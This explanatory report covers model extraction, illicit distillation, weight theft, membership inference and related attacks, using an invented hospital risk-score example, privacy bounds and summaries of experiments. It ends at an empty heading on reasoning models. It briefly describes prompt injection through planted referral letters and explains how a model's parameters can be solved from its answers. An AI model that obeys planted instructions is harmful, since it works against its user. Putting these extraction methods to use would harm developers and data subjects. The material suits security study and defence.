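# Consequences of model theft and privacy attacks for AI developers and users

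## The attacks, the harms and who bears them

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that a training process fits to data. Many companies keep the parameters private and sell access to the model's answers. A customer sends an input through an online interface and receives a prediction, a score or a piece of text. An outsider who controls part of the input may be able to steer the answer. One who studies the answers may learn things about the people in the training data or, after collecting enough of them, may be able to build a working copy of the model. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) drew up a common vocabulary for it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

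### A hospital buys a risk score

In an invented example, a company trains a model on the records of 50,000 heart failure patients from several clinics and sells a hospital access to it, charging by the query. For each new patient, the hospital's software sends an age, some laboratory values and a list of diagnosis codes, and the interface returns the probability that the patient will deteriorate within thirty days. Doctors use this score to decide who gets a monitored bed. The insurer also uses it, and pays more for high-risk patients.

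A billing contractor might discover that adding two marginal diagnosis codes to certain charts pushes patients' scores over the insurer's threshold. The contractor could do this without influencing the model's training or seeing its parameters. The insurer would overpay, and a patient with an inflated score might take a monitored bed from one who needed it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) argues that healthcare is prone to such attacks because a great deal of money moves through complicated billing rules and fraud is already common. By the paper's account, even upcoding, the old practice of searching for combinations of billing codes that raise a payment, is arguably an attack on a reimbursement algorithm.

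A data broker already has a particular woman's age and laboratory results. It sends them to the interface, and the model's prediction is more confident than for similar patients, which suggests her record was among the 50,000. Since everyone in that set had heart failure, the broker has probably learned her diagnosis. The harm falls on the woman, who may never have heard of the company. The company has lost no sales, and the hospital's scores are as accurate as before.

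Then a rival firm opens an account, submits several thousand made-up patient records and trains its own model on the probabilities it gets back. It sells that model at half the price, so the company loses customers and the hospital may well save money. The 50,000 people lose nothing yet, but a firm that never promised them anything now holds a model with traces of their records in it.

### The attacks and the access each one needs

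An attacker's options depend on how much they know about the model. In the black-box setting, they can only send queries and see the answers. In the white-box setting, they also know the parameters, the architecture and the training data. Many cases fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they use the same interface as customers do. White-box attacks serve mainly to test a system against the worst case.

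The contractor's altered chart is an **adversarial input**, one changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate which small change moves the output furthest. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to find the change by trial, but recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, work out the change on it and try that change on the original. This often succeeds because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

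**Prompt injection** is an attack specific to language models, which receive their instructions and the material they read through the same channel and so can treat text in a document as an instruction. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. Suppose the company adds a language model that summarises referral letters for the hospital. Anyone who can get a letter into the hospital's files could then try to influence the summary, without an account on the interface or any knowledge of the parameters.

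**Membership inference** is an attack that determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Training reduces the model's error on the records it uses, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. The attacker must already have all or most of the record. The model's confidence scores make the attack easier, but some versions need only the predicted label. Membership reveals little about a person if the data set is a general census, but it amounts to a diagnosis if the data set comes from a study of a rare disease.

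**Model inversion** uses a model's outputs or parameters to reconstruct features of the people or items it was trained on. The classic version searches for the input that the model assigns most confidently to a given class. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the result is a representative of the class, not an actual training record. In a face-recognition system, each class is one person, so the representative is a recognisable portrait and the attack can be serious. In the hospital's model, the class is "high risk" and its representative would be a typical very sick patient rather than a specific person, so the same attack can be nearly harmless.

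**Training-data extraction** means making a generative model reproduce passages of its training data. It depends on memorisation, the storage of specific training examples in a recoverable form. The risk score is safe from this attack because a model that returns only one number cannot reproduce a record. The letter summariser could be vulnerable if the company trained it on real letters.

### Copying a model, training on its answers, stealing its files

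The rival uses **model extraction**, which means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it and studying the answers. The literature does not consistently distinguish this from training-data extraction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, classify training-data extraction as a form of model extraction because the data are the source of what the model has learned. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, separate attacks that run from a model to its data from attacks that run from one model to another. The second scheme is better for counting losses, since it separates the patient whose data are extracted from the company whose model is copied. The term "privacy" is also used inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues list model extraction among privacy attacks, using "privacy"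 to include the confidentiality of the model, so a tally of "privacy attacks" may include stolen trade secrets as well as medical records.

How closely an attacker can copy a model from its answers depends on the model's size. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) recovered the exact parameters of some simple models from answers alone. The rival may be able to do the same with the hospital's risk score if it is a weighted sum of a few dozen values. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Attackers instead aim for a model that behaves similarly, usually through **distillation**, which means training one model on another's outputs.

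Distillation is ordinary practice. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, often using internal probabilities or other signals that no customer sees. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it takes place within a company or under a permissive licence. Covert copyists generally have only the outputs, and their success depends partly on how many they can gather and how much computing power they can use for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses the term **illicit distillation** for covert, large-scale distillation without the developer's permission. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Model extraction is therefore an aim, distillation is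 a method, and "illicit" means that the developer did not give permission. The alleged copying was done "by asking questions", as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* puts it, without breaking into a computer.

In **weight theft**, an intruder or insider takes the files that hold a model's learned parameters, known as its weights. RAND (2024), a non-profit policy research organisation, explains why this is a more serious loss for a developer than distillation. A distiller still has to train a model and ends up with an imitation, while a thief has the original and needs only the hardware to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. The thief can use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot cut off access. RAND also lists extraction and distillation, alongside bribery and stolen passwords, as ways to obtain a model's weights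 or their equivalent, but the experts it interviewed disagreed about extraction, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

| Attack | Access that can suffice | Who loses first | Who may lose later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Control of part of an input | User | Developer, public |
| Prompt injection | A place to put text that the model will read | User | People whose files the model can open |
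| Membership inference | Answers, plus the record in question | Data subject | Developer |
| Model inversion | Answers; parameters make it much cheaper | Data subject | Developer |
| Training-data extraction | Answers from a generative model | Data subject | Developer |
| Model extraction, illicit distillation | Answers in large numbers | Developer | Data subject, user, public |
| Weight theft | The files themselves | Developer | Data subject, user, public |

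### Four parties and what each can lose

The developer is the company that built the model. The user is whoever relies on its outputs, which here means the hospital and, through it, the patients it treats. A data subject is a person whom the data describes, so the 50,000 former patients are data subjects even if the model is never used in their care. The public is everyone else. One person can belong to two groups. For example, a woman is both a data subject and a user if her old record was used to train the model and the model now scores her new chart.

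Their losses differ in kind as well as size. The company's loss to the rival is money, so a court or a settlement could in principle put the company roughly where it would have been. This is possible even though a secret model that has leaked stays leaked. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time got out irreversibly. Damages can compensate the company because it valued secrecy for the income it brought, and damages replace income. The woman with heart failure had other reasons for keeping her diagnosis private. If her employer learns of it, a payment may help her but won't make the diagnosis private again.

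Manipulated outputs fall somewhere in between, because only some of the harm can be undone. The insurer can recover an overpayment, and a doctor who spots a wrong score in time can ignore it, but nobody can go back and give a monitored bed to a patient who went without one last week. A subtler harm is the loss of warranted trust, where users rely on a model's outputs only as much as those outputs are reliable. A hospital that never discovers what the contractor did will keep trusting unreliable scores, while one that finds out may throw out the whole system, including the many scores that were right.

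The risk to the public depends on what the model can do. A copied risk score endangers no one outside the hospital. A copy of one of the most capable general models, however, may keep the original's abilities but lose the training and filters that make it refuse to help with, say, a biological weapon. Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic both argue this, and it is plausible, since someone copying a model for its coding skill has little reason to collect examples of it refusing requests. But both speak for developers, who lose business to copies whether or not the copies are safe, and neither document reports a test of a copied model's safeguards.

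The company alone decides how much its interface reveals, and the former patients, who lose most from disclosure, have no say. The rival's copying hurts the company's finances immediately, but the broker's discovery hurts the company only if a regulator, a court or an angry customer holds it responsible.

### How one attack leads to another harm

Copying a model is the clearest case of an attack that leads to other harms. A rival with a copy can query it without limit, because the company's logs and rate limits no longer apply. Tramèr and colleagues measured how much a copy helps an attacker who wants private data, using a model that recognised 40 people's faces. An earlier inversion method, working directly through the interface, needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, and so around 800,000 for all 40. They instead built a copy with 41,216 queries, about a twentieth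 as many, and ran the inversion on the copy. This produced all 40 faces, which looked the same as those from the original model. The reduction depends on how many faces the attacker wants. For two faces, both routes take about the same number of queries, and for one, the direct route takes fewer.

Copying a model can itself expose training data. A kernel logistic regression model stores some of its training records as parameters, so anyone who solves for the parameters recovers recognisable versions of those records. This type of model is less common, and no commercial service offered it when Tramèr and colleagues wrote.

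A copy of a model also lets an attacker test adversarial inputs without being seen, so the theft can harm users as well as the developer. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who got past the security company Proofpoint's email filter by training a substitute and applying what they learned from it to the real system. The hospital's contractor could similarly use a copy to choose the two codes before changing any charts.

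One attack can make another easier or harder. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning, the planting of bad examples in the training data, made a model more vulnerable to membership inference. They also cite work in which a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the same way, made a model harder to copy. Defenses also differ in which attacks they cover. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a trained model reveals, protects against membership inference but offers no guarantee against model extraction.

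Disclosure damages trust in a different way. If the hospital reads in a newspaper that outsiders can identify former patients, it may stop sending charts to the interface. The hospital would have good reason to doubt that the company can keep records private, but the scores would be as accurate as before, so some patients would miss a correct warning.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical result can hold against every attacker, including those using methods not yet invented, but it does not show whether anyone will attack. Such results also cover few systems. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind cryptographers expect, so developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work. Experiments show that an attack succeeds under stated conditions. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, copied models hosted by Amazon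 and by BigML, a smaller machine-learning service, but they had trained those models in their own accounts. The experiment proved that the services were vulnerable, but no owner lost money.

Experiments may also give a wrong idea of what attackers do in practice. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

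Incidents and observed campaigns show that attacks happen, but the counts need to be read with care. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, but that figure doesn't show how many succeeded. RAND warns that publicly known attacks are only a part of those that take place, since most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. A developer can use its logs to count the queries a copyist sent, but to estimate the sales lost to the copy, economists must make assumptions about what customers would otherwise have bought. Courts settle who must pay whom only in disputes that reach them, and a patient who never learns that their information was disclosed will not sue.

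Surveys measure what people believe, so the hospital's doctors might give the risk score their highest marks in the same month that the contractor is altering charts. Tests of defences measure how much usefulness a model loses in exchange for protection. If the company rounds its probabilities to "high" and "low", the rival needs many more queries to copy the model, but the doctor can no longer tell a patient at 51 per cent from a patient at 95.

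## What mathematical results guarantee and rule out

### Solving for a simple model

The rival that copied the hospital's risk score sent it several thousand made-up patients. If the score is a logistic regression, one of the most widely used models for yes-or-no predictions, a few dozen would have been enough. A logistic regression multiplies each of a patient's d input values by a weight, adds the products to a constant and converts the total into a probability. With x for the inputs, w for the weights and β for the constant, the probability is

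p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who knows p can reverse the conversion by computing the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals w·x + β. Each answer from the interface therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable answers determine the whole model.

Suppose the score had only two inputs, the patient's age in decades above 60 and a rescaled laboratory value. Three invented patients would then give the rival everything:

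| Inputs sent | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2.0 | The constant is −2.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.182 | −1.5 | The weight on age is 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.310 | −0.8 | The weight on the laboratory value is 1.2 |

The rival can now score patients it never asked about. For inputs (2, 1), the log-odds are −2.0 + 1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2, a probability of 55 per cent, and the company's interface would return the same figure. The queries must be independent. If the rival had sent (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), it could have predicted the third answer from the other two, and it would know the sum of the two weights but neither weight. Exact recovery also requires exact probabilities, although mild rounding causes only small errors. With the three answers rounded to whole percentages, the rival would calculate weights of 0.48 and 1.19.

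Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions built from public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten US cents at Google's 2016 prices. The copies' outputs matched the originals' on every input tested. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model takes, not on the amount of training data, so paying for 50,000 patient records instead of 500 does not make a model harder to copy.

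### Why large networks resist the same method

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it, most simply the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The weights in one layer multiply values that already depend on unknown weights in earlier layers, so taking log-odds no longer produces linear equations. Tramèr and colleagues therefore searched numerically for parameters that fitted the answers. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. Such a search can stop at a local minimum, where no small adjustment to the parameters improves the fit but the copy still behaves differently from the original.

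The equations also have many correct solutions. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, point out that one can reorder the neurons in a layer, or double a neuron's incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights, without changing any output. Any of these equivalent versions would serve a thief equally well, so having many solutions does not protect the owner. The thief has a harder problem if a copy matches the original on a test set without having equivalent parameters, because it may then differ on other inputs. Biswas and colleagues gave their attack access to the original's internal values, which no customer would have. On two networks that classify small photographs, the reconstructed models still agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 per cent of images.

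Cryptographers have nevertheless found methods that aim to recover a network exactly. The output of a ReLU network is linear within each region of the input space and bends where a neuron switches on or off, and these bends carry information about that neuron's weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presents an attack based on this structure and applies it to a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. The number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially with the size of the network. Practical attacks have lagged behind this theoretical result. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), all earlier research had managed one necessary step, recovering each neuron's weights up to scale and sign, on at most three layers, partly because the equations left the weights of deeper neurons undetermined.

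The guarantee is weaker still if the interface returns only a label. A proof that extraction takes polynomial time in that case assumed that every neuron is on as often as it is off. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, and that neurons that never switch off can make the attack infeasible. Numerical errors also build up from layer to layer, so reliable extraction in practice remains an open problem.

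The field is advancing quickly, but its results are still limited. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the earlier assumption that the attacker knows the layout of an image-recognition network. Its main test models had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by one or two ordinary layers. Extracting the smallest model took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes.

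For commercial language models, theorists mostly ask whether an attacker can reproduce a model's behaviour. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that an efficient algorithm can copy any language model whose output distribution has a simple structure called low rank, if the attacker can choose the queries. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the approach to a class of models that it presents as a reasonable approximation of modern systems. The attacker must be able to read the model's logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each next word, so the theorem does not cover an interface that returns only text. "Efficient" here means polynomial time, which can still require far more computation than any attacker could carry out.

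### A limit on membership inference

The data broker wants to know whether a certain woman's record was among the 50,000. Any test the broker uses has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it labels as members, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it labels as members. **Membership advantage** is TPR minus FPR. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

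Differential privacy puts a ceiling on this number. A training procedure satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if adding or removing one person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The broker's verdict is itself an outcome of training, since it depends on the model. Applying the definition to the verdict "member" and then to the verdict "not a member" gives

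TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR)

Write A for the advantage, TPR − FPR. Adding the two lines gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε × (1 − A), and rearranging gives

A ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues proved a slightly more general version in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020). Their bound improved on two earlier ones. The bound in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), e^ε − 1, exceeds 1 once ε is above 0.69, so it rules out nothing beyond that point. The bound in *That which we call private* (2019), 1 − e^−ε, gives 0.63 at ε = 1, where the newer bound gives 0.46. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because an attacker can reach the limit in some cases, as *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes.

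An advantage of 0.46 allows, for example, a test that catches 73 per cent of members and wrongly flags 27 per cent of non-members. At ε = 8 the limit is 0.999, which allows a nearly perfect test. A company that advertises differential privacy at ε = 8 has therefore proved almost nothing about the worst case.

Its patients may still be fairly safe. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible data set, even against an attacker who knows all the records but one, and real brokers know much less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) studies a weaker guarantee, against an attacker who has a list of candidates and knows only that a random half of them were used. It describes a procedure that fails ordinary differential privacy at every finite ε, yet no attacker with this limited knowledge can be right about a given person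 more than two-thirds of the time. A procedure with a large ε can therefore protect people well, but the evidence that it does has to come from other arguments or from attempted attacks, which a later section covers.

Even with a small ε, the bound on advantage assumes that members and non-members come independently from the same population. If all the training records came from a few clinics with distinctive patients or testing habits, the broker could learn what those clinics' records look like and recognise the woman's as one of them. Differential privacy limits what her own record contributes to the model, but not what thousands of similar records reveal together. Humphries and colleagues showed that the bound fails in this situation.

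### How often "member" is true

Advantage does not account for how rare members are. Suppose the broker holds the records of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, and can choose between a cautious test and a loose one.

| | Cautious test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 10% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 40% |
| Advantage | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| Members flagged | 100 | 500 |
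| Non-members flagged | 99 | 39,600 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 1.2% |

The two tests have almost the same advantage. The loose one gives the broker almost no information about anyone, because a flag raises the chance of membership only from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The cautious one misses nine members in ten, but it raises the chance for each person it flags to 50 per cent. Everyone in the training data had heart failure, so an insurer or employer might act on those odds, which could also harm the 99 people flagged by mistake.

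*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) concludes that advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues proposed judging attacks by how many members they find while wrongly flagging at most about one non-member in a thousand. They found that most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard and that their own attack, LiRA, did much better. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's flags become much less trustworthy when members are rare and the developer has trained the model to avoid overfitting.

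The base rate also makes differential privacy look more useful than the advantage bound suggests. The cautious test flags members 100 times as often as non-members, which is possible only if e^ε is at least 100, or ε is at least about 4.6. A guarantee of ε = 1 still permits the loose test, which does little harm, but it rules out the more dangerous cautious test, because a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent can then catch at most 0.27 per cent of members.

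Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general limit in *Bounding Membership Inference*. Under pure ε-differential privacy, a flag can multiply the odds that someone was a member by at most e^ε, if records enter the training data independently. In the broker's case, those odds start at 1 to 99.

| ε | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible share of correct flags, if 1% are members |
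|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 36% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 97% |

The right-hand column is probably the one a patient would care about, but it does not apply to the version of differential privacy that developers normally use for neural networks, which lets the guarantee fail by a small amount, δ. Thudi and colleagues constructed a simple model with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 on which an attacker can become almost certain of being right by answering "member" only when the trained model looks extreme enough. Training seldom produces a model that extreme, so the attacker can seldom be this certain.

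### When accuracy depends on single records

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model, but some accurate predictions may depend on a single record. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives the standard argument for this. It assumes that the population consists of many subgroups, with a "long tail" of rare ones, and that the learning algorithm has no advance information about how common each subgroup is. It also assumes that the algorithm cannot determine the right answer for some subgroups without an example from them in its training data.

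One of the 50,000 patients might have heart failure caused by a rare inherited muscle disease. If she represents a subgroup that makes up one in 50,000 future patients, memorizing her outcome will improve the score for that subgroup. But her condition may be so rare that the hospital will never see it again, and then memorizing her outcome is useless. It is impossible to tell from a single record which is true. To achieve the lowest average error, an algorithm therefore has to memorize the outcome of every such patient, including those whose outcomes turn out to be useless for future predictions.

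Feldman's theorem puts a price on forgetting them:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency, in the population, of a subgroup that appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman worked out a case with 50,000 possible subgroups and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup. An algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, which is about 15 per cent with ten classes.

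Feldman measures memorisation of a label as the probability that the model gets an example right when trained with it, minus the same probability when trained without it. The two training sets differ by one record, so the derivation used for the broker's test applies here too. At ε = 1 the measure cannot exceed 0.46, just under the 0.5 that Feldman suggests as a threshold for calling a label memorised. Strong privacy therefore conflicts directly with good predictions for one-off patients, and the loss of accuracy is greatest for people in small subgroups. A later section reports how large that loss is in tests.

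The theorem covers only labels, which is narrower than its title suggests. For the muscle-disease patient, the label is whether she deteriorated, not the contents of her chart. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, went further and described prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) continues this line of work. But these problems were chosen to make a proof possible, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes it as unclear how far they represent typical data sets. If kidney function predicts the rare patient's outcome as well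 as it predicts everyone else's, the model does not need to memorize her record. Even when a model must contain certain information, an outsider may not be able to extract it.

### When robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found a comparable conflict for adversarial inputs. They invented a classification task with two labels. Each input contains one strong clue, which matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time, and many weak clues, each barely better than chance. With 10,000 suitable weak clues, a classifier that averages them and ignores the strong one is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

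The attacker may shift every clue slightly. In this example, each weak clue has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1. A shift of 0.06 is tiny compared with that random variation, but applying it to all 10,000 weak clues moves their means to 0.03 in the direction of the wrong label. The averaging classifier is then wrong almost every time. The strong clue is either +1 or −1, so the same shift barely changes it.

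No classifier for this task can be 99 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs and also withstand the attack. An attacked input with a correct strong clue and reversed weak clues is indistinguishable from an ordinary input of the other class whose strong clue is wrong. Ordinary inputs with a wrong strong clue make up 5 per cent of all cases. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it must follow the weak clues on at least four-fifths of them. Under attack, it will therefore be right on at most 20 per cent of the inputs whose strong clue is correct. These are 95 per cent of the total, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95 per cent accurate with or without an attack. More training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the task itself.

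Critics dispute how many real tasks resemble this one. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if examples of different classes always lie far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to small changes. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports measurements showing that the classes in several image data sets are far enough apart for the changes researchers usually test. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility, noting that a model may still rely on fragile clues even where a better classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise locates the difficulty in learning a robust classifier that works on new data, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

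The critics seem to have the stronger argument for pictures of cats and lorries, since no invisible change can turn one into the other. But with a risk score, two patients with nearly identical charts may have different outcomes, so the classes overlap and the reassuring theorem does not apply. Whether the hospital's model faces a severe conflict between accuracy and robustness would depend on how much of its accuracy comes from inputs that a billing contractor can alter, such as marginal diagnosis codes, and how much comes from laboratory values, which are harder to fake.

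None of these results shows how often anyone attacks or what an attack costs. In 2020 Humphries and colleagues knew of no public case of membership inference against a model in real use, and they could not have predicted this from any value of ε.

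## Experiments on copying a model through its answers

### Right answers and the same answers

The rival that copied the hospital's risk score wants to sell its copy, so the copy has to predict correctly which patients will deteriorate. The billing contractor wants to know which diagnosis codes push the company's score over the insurer's threshold, so its copy has to give the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish between **accuracy**, the share of cases a copy gets right, and **fidelity**, the share on which it agrees with the original.

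Suppose the original sorts 100 patients into high and low risk and is right about 80 of them. Two copies might compare with it like this:

| | Same answer as the original | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 80 |
| Copy A | 96 | 78 |
| Copy B | 76 | 84 |

Copy A differs from the original on four patients, and the original was right about three of them. Copy B differs on 24, correcting 14 of the original's mistakes and adding 10 of its own. The rival would prefer B because it makes fewer mistakes, while the contractor would prefer A because it matches the original more closely. A copy that was right about every patient would agree with the original on only 80 patients.

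In practice, a copy can agree closely with the original model and still often be wrong. Xiao (2025), in *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods*, copied a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One copy agreed with the original on 92.5 per cent of reviews but classified only 67.1 per cent correctly, because the original was right only 72.5 per cent of the time.

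High fidelity is usually the harder goal. Training starts from random values, so two models that learn from identical data still disagree on some inputs. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the original's training data and settings, yet the best copy reached only 93.4 per cent fidelity. Solving directly for the parameters avoids this problem in small networks. Jagielski and colleagues did this for two-layer networks, and their copies agreed with the originals on every test input.

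Copies made by training have since become more faithful, but making them takes many queries. Xiao gave the copy better starting values and more neurons than the original. On a standard set of small photographs, the copy then reached 99 per cent fidelity with 50 million computer-generated queries, a thousand for each of the 50,000 photographs used to train the original. A method that used fewer queries, drawn mainly from 50,000 real photographs, reached 88 per cent.

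### One layer of a commercial model

Nobody has copied a large commercial language model exactly, but in 2024 researchers recovered a small part of several. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the shape of the final layer. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each choice, it summarises the text so far in a list of h numbers, and its final layer converts them into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary:

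scores = W × g

Here g is the list of h numbers and W is the table of parameters in the final layer. A typical h is a few thousand, while a vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five scores would be a combination of the same two lists. An outsider who had seen two independent answers could write any other answer as a combination of those two. An outsider can therefore find h, the model's width, by counting the independent answers, and the same calculation yields a version of W.

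The researchers first tried this on six models whose widths were public, and in five cases they were off by at most one. In the sixth, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and it turned out that the model really used only 757 dimensions. They then applied it to models that OpenAI was selling:

| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
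| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, two versions | Correct but unpublished | $200 and $800 | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimates) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers stopped there and only estimated the cost of the full layer, to keep the weights secure.

They did not obtain enough to run a model. The recovered layer differs from the real one by an unknown change of coordinates, and all the layers beneath it remained secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach the next one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this barrier to what the interface reveals, not to a technique that researchers have yet to find. The width is still a trade secret of some value because it often indicates a model's total size.

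The attack relied on options that let customers see token probabilities and adjust the chance of particular tokens. OpenAI had permitted the experiment, and before publishing, the researchers warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Many providers now restrict token probabilities, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). The restrictions also affected some honest customers, who had used these options to control what a model writes.

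### The 2023 finding that copies learned style

Most people who copy a model want its abilities and have little use for its parameters. In early 2023, several groups trained small, freely available models on answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Users had already posted these conversations online, so the researchers did not need to query ChatGPT for them.

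About 70 paid raters then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote each. They judged about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. Starting with a larger model improved the results, but adding more conversations did not.

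The raters had responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13 per cent of the time, and the copy with the most training did so 81 per cent of the time. ChatGPT, when asked again, did so 83 per cent of the time. The copy also learned to sound confident. When asked about a machine-learning technique, it gave a neat, authoritative-sounding answer that was completely wrong.

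Narrow copying worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions with answers, and training on these raised the same model's score from 20 to 27, closing more than half the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training on huge amounts of text, and that a modest amount of copying mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. They thought imitation posed little threat to a company with a much stronger underlying model, but more to one that had only added its own training data to a public model.

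The copies in this study produced less toxic text than the models they started from, because they had learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. A copyist who collected only programming answers would probably not get this benefit. Whether copies lose safety training, as the developers warn, therefore seems to depend on what the copyist collects.

### Reasoning models

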